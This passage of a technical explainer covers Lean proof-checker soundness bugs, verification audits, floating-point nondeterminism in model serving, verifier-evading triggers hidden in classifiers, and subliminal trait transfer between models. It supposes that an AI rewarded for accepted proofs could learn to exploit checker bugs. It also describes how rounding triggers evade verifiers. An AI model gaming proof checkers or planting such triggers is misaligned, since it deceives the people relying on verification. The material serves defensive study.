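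Lean's kernel handled certain complicated data types by building a simplified copy of the definition and checking the copy. The copy left out any parameter that none of the data type's fields used, so the kernel never checked the value supplied for that parameter and could accept an invalid expression there. An earlier stage rejects such expressions in ordinary source code, but a program could bypass that stage and send the definition straight to the kernel.

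Lean can export a proof so that a separately written kernel can check it again. An older version of nanoda, the best-known outside checker, also accepted the Collatz disproof. It didn't have Lean's bug, but an unrelated bug made it accept the hidden expression as valid. The nanoda developers had fixed that bug a week before the Lean bug was reported.

AI systems found several more faults that summer. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found others with the company's internal models, including three in Lean's release notes for 14 September 2026:

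| Repaired by | Fault | Result of an outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel accepted some definitions with stray variables | The recommended checking procedure was unaffected |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped some parameters (the Collatz bug) | An older nanoda accepted the disproof because of its own bug |
| 1 August | Several other programming mistakes | nanoda caught them all |
| 14 September | The kernel's answer could depend on which questions it had answered before | nanoda caught both known exploits |
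| 14 September | The kernel skipped a check when it couldn't work out an expression's type | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 14 September | A counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

All of these required deliberately constructed input, so an ordinary mistake in a proof was unlikely to trigger them.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), written two days after the Collatz repair, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson argues that kernels should be much smaller. He also doubts the value of outside checkers, because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel missed. The later results in the table partly answer this objection, since nanoda rejected most of the new exploits. But testers built those exploits on purpose, so the results don't show that outside checkers have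 caught errors in proofs people were relying on.

Outside checkers protect better against accidents than against attacks. To go undetected, an accidental error would have to trigger faults in two programs at once, while an attacker who knows both faults can write one proof that exploits both. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might learn to do this. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that anyone who read the Collatz disproof could tell that it cheated, but its author has bet that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

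### Verifying the checker

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Claude as it wrote a checker called con-leche and proved that the checker can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Such a checker is closer to what Littlewood and Rushby's argument about two-channel systems requires, because engineers can credibly argue that it has no logical errors.

The proof about con-leche has its own trusted computing base, which includes the official Lean kernel that checked the proof and the Lean compiler and runtime that con-leche runs on. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes a second version, con-ron, written in Rust, with a proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime would probably not also exist in Rust's, so using both checkers guards against such faults.

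Set theory is still an assumption. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) compares Lean's logic with standard set theory plus an axiom that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. It proves that the two can prove exactly the same statements within a broad class of statements about numbers and sets of numbers. For an engineer, this assumption is a much smaller risk than a programming mistake in a checker or a gap in the specification.

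### Rechecking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of primes. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of it in Lean. Nobody could read that much in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on 21 November.

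They could do so because the statement is short: if the zeta function is 0 at a point s, and s isn't one of the known exceptions, then the real part of s is ½. The definitions it needs were already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had examined them. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

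Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the other checks:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones.
- The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.
- nanoda accepted the exported proof after about 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads.
- con-leche accepted it after 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 threads.
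- A third outside checker, lean4lean, accepted every file, although it needed a higher time limit for five of them.

The export contains only data, so malicious code in the proof's source files could not interfere with the checkers that read it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron didn't support one of the data types in the proof, so they returned no verdict. IronFleet's build tool should also have returned no verdict when its prover crashed.

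Rechecking a proof this large takes considerable resources. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and De Moura acknowledges that the current method won't scale to the largest libraries, one of which already has more than 50 million lines.

Other proofs have statements that are much harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most complicated ones. The article also examines 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did.

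A correct Lean proof doesn't establish that a written version of the argument is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. The same problem arises in software when engineers prove a property of a model and then write the program by hand.

### Whether proof removes faults or only moves them

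Of the 16 bugs, 11 were ordinary programming faults in the connecting code and its runtime, and could also have occurred without a proof. The other five were in specifications and verification tools, and exist only because someone tried to verify the systems. None of these five made a server crash or return a wrong result, but they matter because they could hide a future bug. These counts don't support the view that proof only moves faults to places nobody checks.

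A fault survives in a verified part only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier misses it. This helps explain why the researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. The comparison is rough because the unverified systems are larger, have more features and have many more users to report problems.

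Earlier compiler tests support the same conclusion. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of those bugs were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. According to kirancodes.me, none of CompCert's bugs were in its verified optimisation stages.

But a proof removes only the kinds of fault that its specification rules out. Verdi's server, for example, ran out of memory inside code generated from a verified program. The verified parts may also account for only a small share of the bugs. The 12 protocol bugs were among 555 reports, 390 of which concerned storage and management tools. Even a perfect proof of every protocol would have prevented only about 2% of the reported bugs, although some of those might have been among the most harmful.

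Extending the proof to the connecting code appears to help. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting code.

### Auditing what a proof depends on

An engineer who receives a verified system can work through four questions:

1. **What does the specification require?** Someone who didn't write the specification should read it, including every definition it uses. A useful test is to disable an important function and run the verification again. If the proof still passes, the specification doesn't require that function.
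2. **What does the proof cover?** List the files and functions that have no theorem, starting with those that read input from outside. Build the program from a clean copy, and compare the final theorem with a separately written statement of the requirement.
3. **What does the proof assume?** Print the list of axioms, and write down what the verified code expects from the network, disk, memory and libraries. Then test those expectations with duplicated packets, interrupted writes and oversized inputs. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of such tests that detected 13 of their 16 bugs.
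4. **Who checked the checker?** Run current versions of at least two independently written checkers on an exported proof. Also give the verification tools a false statement, and stop the prover halfway through, to make sure that neither produces a report of success.

Each question can expose faults that the others miss. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small Lean files, six of them deceptive, and all seven compiled. Three of the deceptive files changed the meaning of familiar terms. An independent kernel accepted these three too, so only a reader could detect the change. Listing the axioms exposed two others, and rechecking with a kernel exposed the last.

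The list of axioms also exposed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. For one unusual input, a compiled function returned a whole piece of text, while its definition in Lean's logic gives an empty one. A proof that used both results could derive a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, but the proof relied on running compiled code, which Lean recorded as an extra axiom.

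For the crosswind car, the list of axioms would include the network's contract, so an auditor would have to find the solver's result and confirm that it applies to the network file the car uses.

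## When arithmetic and hardware change what a model does

Even if the auditor finds the right network file, the car may not compute what the solver analysed. The file contains the weights, but it doesn't determine the order in which the computer adds numbers or how many digits it keeps. Most descriptions of a model omit these details, usually without harm, but sometimes the details change what the model does.

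### How the order of addition can change an answer

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. Double precision, a 64-bit format, keeps about 16 digits. The number 10<sup>20</sup> + 1 has 21 digits, so the computer rounds it to 10<sup>20</sup>. As a result, (10<sup>20</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 1.

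The errors are normally tiny. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, gives an example in which adding eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different totals, all within 10<sup>−16</sup> of the correct answer, 0. But a language model uses its calculations to score each possible next token, and at "temperature zero" it always picks the token with the highest score.

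Suppose a computer rounds each result to three significant digits. Token A's score is 10 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04, and token B's is 10.1. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 10.04 to 10.0 each time, so A ends with 10.0 and the model picks B. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and 10.16 rounds to 10.2, so the model picks A. The chosen token becomes part of the input for every later step, so the rest of the answer can change.

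### Why a busy server gives different answers

Thinking Machines found that such differences arise because the number of other requests on the server varies. A common explanation had been that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but a processor that repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

A server handles several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is small, the software may split one long sum between two cores to keep both busy, calculating (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch is large, each core can take a whole sum and calculate ((a + b) + c) + d. Users can't see or control how busy the server is, so to them the answers seem to vary at random.

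Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a different answer isn't necessarily worse.

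Rewriting the operations so that they add in the same order for every batch size made all 1,000 answers identical. The fix slowed the software. A smaller model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Later work has tried to reduce this slowdown. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured the fixed-order mode of SGLang, a serving program, and found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. When one request in a batch of 11 needed this mode, the others slowed down too, and total speed fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Its system instead generates tokens at full speed, then checks them by recomputing them in blocks of a fixed size and discards everything after the first mismatch. It reached 911 tokens per second in the same test. In the worst workload,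 it had to generate about 11% of the tokens again.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast operations but always gives them a batch of the same size, filling empty places with dummy requests. It processes each new prompt separately. One step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with fixed-order operations.

CoRun's guarantee applies only if the hardware, software and number format stay the same. Controlling the arithmetic is also not enough, because the scheduler and the memory of earlier tokens must supply the same inputs each time (*Vosti*, 2026). Some models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. In these models, other users' requests can affect which experts process a token (*DiFR*, 2025). A change of experts can alter the calculation far more than rounding does.

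These differences matter in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then trains on them. If the generating and training programs calculate slightly different probabilities, the model is in effect training on answers from a slightly different model. In a Thinking Machines experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Using identical arithmetic in both programs prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

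### When a proof covers the wrong arithmetic

A verifier may prove a property of a neural network in exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its calculations. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such proofs can fail as a result. They darkened images until a verifier could only just prove that small changes would not alter the label, then searched for a small change that did alter it when the network ran on a real computer. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the same networks and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these successes. The proportion would be much lower for ordinary images, which are not so close to the limit of what the verifier can prove.

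Many verifiers round their bounds outward so that their own rounding can't invalidate the proof. This still doesn't cover every order of addition that the deployed network might use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, demonstrate this with a neuron that computes

1 + 1 + … + 1 + ω − ω,

with 512 ones and ω = 2<sup>53</sup>. In double precision, ω + 1 rounds to ω. Adding from left to right gives 512, which is also the exact answer. A computer that starts with ω loses every 1 and gets 0. A verifier that adds from left to right obtains an interval around 512, so its bound is correct for the mathematical network but excludes the 0 that the deployed network may produce. An attacker can connect this neuron to the rest of the network so that a 0 makes it give wrong answers.

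Szász and colleagues hid several such triggers in a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly when the trigger was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the trigger above and another that responded to a change between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. All ten caught an easier trigger, which on one graphics processor was active for single images but not for batches of ten. The trigger with 512 ones stayed inactive in all eight computing environments tested, so it is evidence of a gap in the proofs, not a practical attack. The precision trigger is more worrying, because engineers often verify a network in one format and run it in another.

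Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters without an attacker. He used a verifier that checks whether the network's margin m, the gap between its highest score and another label's score, exceeds the most it could fall. The margin can fall by at most Lε, where L is its largest change per unit of change in the input and ε is the largest input change allowed, so the label is safe in exact arithmetic if m > Lε. For ordinary trained networks, he found failures only at ε below about 0.000002. He found none among the test images at the usual values of 0.14 to 0.3.

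He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding such large numbers removes digits that carry the useful signal. The network's accuracy stayed at 98%, but 24 of the 9,549 images with a proof now had a counterexample. For a classifier of small colour photographs, 7.9% of the proofs failed after a similar change.

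Murray's remedy is to calculate a limit E on the total effect of rounding and require m > Lε + E. It takes a few milliseconds per image. The limit can be tighter if engineers also run the network at high precision and measure the size of its internal values. These are the proportions of test images with a proof:

| Images | Exact arithmetic assumed | With the rounding limit | With the tighter limit |
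|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

With 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in language models, the method proves nothing. An alternative is to restrict the network to whole-number multiples of a fixed unit, which add up to the same result in any order as long as the totals stay within range. Jia and Rinard recommend this, but note that researchers know less about how to train and verify such networks.

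The proof for the crosswind car can allow for rounding in the same way as Murray's check. If rounding can change the network's output by at most 0.001, the solver should prove that the network stays within 1.249 of the ideal value, rather than within 1.25. Engineers also have to prove the 0.001 bound, because a margin that only looks large enough doesn't guarantee the result.

### Compressed models and faults in serving software

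Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these are spread evenly from −1 to 1, they are about 0.13 apart, and a weight of 0.45 is rounded to 0.47. Practical methods choose the values more carefully, but the compressed network is still a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't apply to it.

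Compression differs from batch effects because it changes the weights in the same way for every run, so repeating a prompt won't reveal it. An average score can also hide it, and customers may not know that a provider has compressed a model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open-weight model has performed differently at different providers, which is consistent with differences in quantisation, serving software and prompt templates. As with any replacement part, engineers should compare a compressed model with the original case by case. If important cases get worse, engineers can store some or all of the weights with more bits, which takes more memory.

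Faults in serving software can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

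The third fault began with a rounding mismatch. Claude's software calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Two operations could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token from the candidates. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. That search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching on debugging tools could change whether the bug appeared.

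Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Its tests had missed the problems partly because their results were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 1,000 questions sends about eight there. Even if all eight answers are wrong, the score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 2.5 points for a model that scores 80%. Anthropic now plans to use more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live service.

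### Faulty chips and flipped bits

Hardware can also return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A processor may have a defect that causes errors only in certain calculations or at certain temperatures. A particle from a cosmic ray can flip a single bit in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Suppose a model stores a weight of 0.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight to about 0.504, which will rarely matter. Flipping the first bit of the exponent changes it to 2<sup>127</sup>, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which can ruin every calculation that uses it.

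Error-correcting memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. It can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two, but it can't detect a processor that adds incorrectly. To catch that kind of error, engineers can run the calculation on two separate chips, which doubles the computation, or use a checksum. When a network multiplies a matrix by a list of inputs, the sum of the outputs should equal the result of adding the matrix's rows together into a single row, then multiplying that row by the inputs. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, this check adds only about one row's worth of multiplication.

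Because of rounding, the two totals in a checksum rarely match exactly, so the check has to tolerate small differences. A corruption smaller than the tolerance will pass. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking calculations done by outside providers, sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation to keep undetected corruptions small.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the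 remaining answers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose the teacher's.

A simplified network shows how this could happen. Suppose a single weight w affects two scores, 3w for the word "cat" and 2w for the number 700. Training the teacher to like cats raises w from 1 to 1.1, so the teacher also writes 700 slightly more often. A student with the same starting weights learns to write 700 as often as the teacher by raising its own w to 1.1, which also raises its score for "cat". In a different network, the weight that affects 700 may not affect the score for "cat".

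In real models, a trait involves many weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction given to the teacher shifts the teacher's internal state in a particular direction, and that training shifts the student's state in nearly the same direction. Reversing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complicated traits can also transfer. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, a larger gain than adding a fixed shift could achieve, although the students always performed worse than their teachers.

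*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must have the same starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise. They trained many students on number lists from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no added preference. These are their results for small Pythia models:

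| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal. The effect doesn't require shared starting weights, but they make it much stronger in these models. The difference was smaller in OLMo, another model family. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language, so they may overstate the risk in normal use.

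The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that a student model answered "wolves" 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but only 12.9% of the time without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, so this limit doesn't hold for every model.

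Deleting every mention of a trait from the training data therefore does not reliably stop a student model from picking it up from its teacher. Using a teacher from a different model family usually weakens the transfer but may not prevent it. A developer can measure the remaining transfer by training a second student on data from a teacher without the trait and comparing the two students, which requires an additional dataset and training run. The test should include the instructions used in training, because the trait may not appear without them.

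### Telling the cases apart

Small errors mostly cancel when they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. If 10,000 additions each introduce an error of about one unit, the total error is typically around 100 units. If the errors all have the same sign, the total is about 10,000 units. Even a small total error can have a large effect if the next step is a choice between two nearly equal options, or if the useful signal is a small difference between large numbers.

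Different tests reveal different causes:

| Cause | Usual effect | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding | Mostly averages out | Compare the scores, rather than the text, at two precisions |
| Rounding near a tie between tokens | Changes the rest of the answer | Repeat the prompt and vary the batch size |
| Huge numbers that cancel | Rounding error swamps the result | Change the precision |
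| Quantisation | The same change in every run | Compare with the uncompressed model case by case |
| Serving fault | Affects some requests or batch sizes | Send the same tests to the live service and a trusted copy |
| Faulty chip | Errors on one machine | Repeat the calculation on another machine |
| Inherited trait | A lasting preference | Compare with a student of a neutral teacher |

Changing only one condition at a time helps isolate the cause, starting with identical repeats on an otherwise idle machine. If the repeats differ, the likely causes are random sampling, an operation that adds in an unpredictable order, or a fault. If they agree but a larger batch changes the answer, the cause is probably the order of addition, the choice of experts, or a bug that depends on batch size. Repeating the test with operations that add in a fixed order can separate these. If the answer still changes,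 rounding is not the main problem.

A few repeated runs can easily miss a rare difference. The answer "New York City" appeared in eight of 1,000 runs, so a tester would need about 370 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester should also check whether the variations affect success on the task, because many will be harmless changes in wording.

Higher precision helps find the cause of a problem, but it can also make the problem disappear. The network with the precision trigger worked normally in 64-bit arithmetic and failed on almost every image in 32-bit arithmetic. The final tests therefore have to use the same number format, software and hardware that the system will use in operation.
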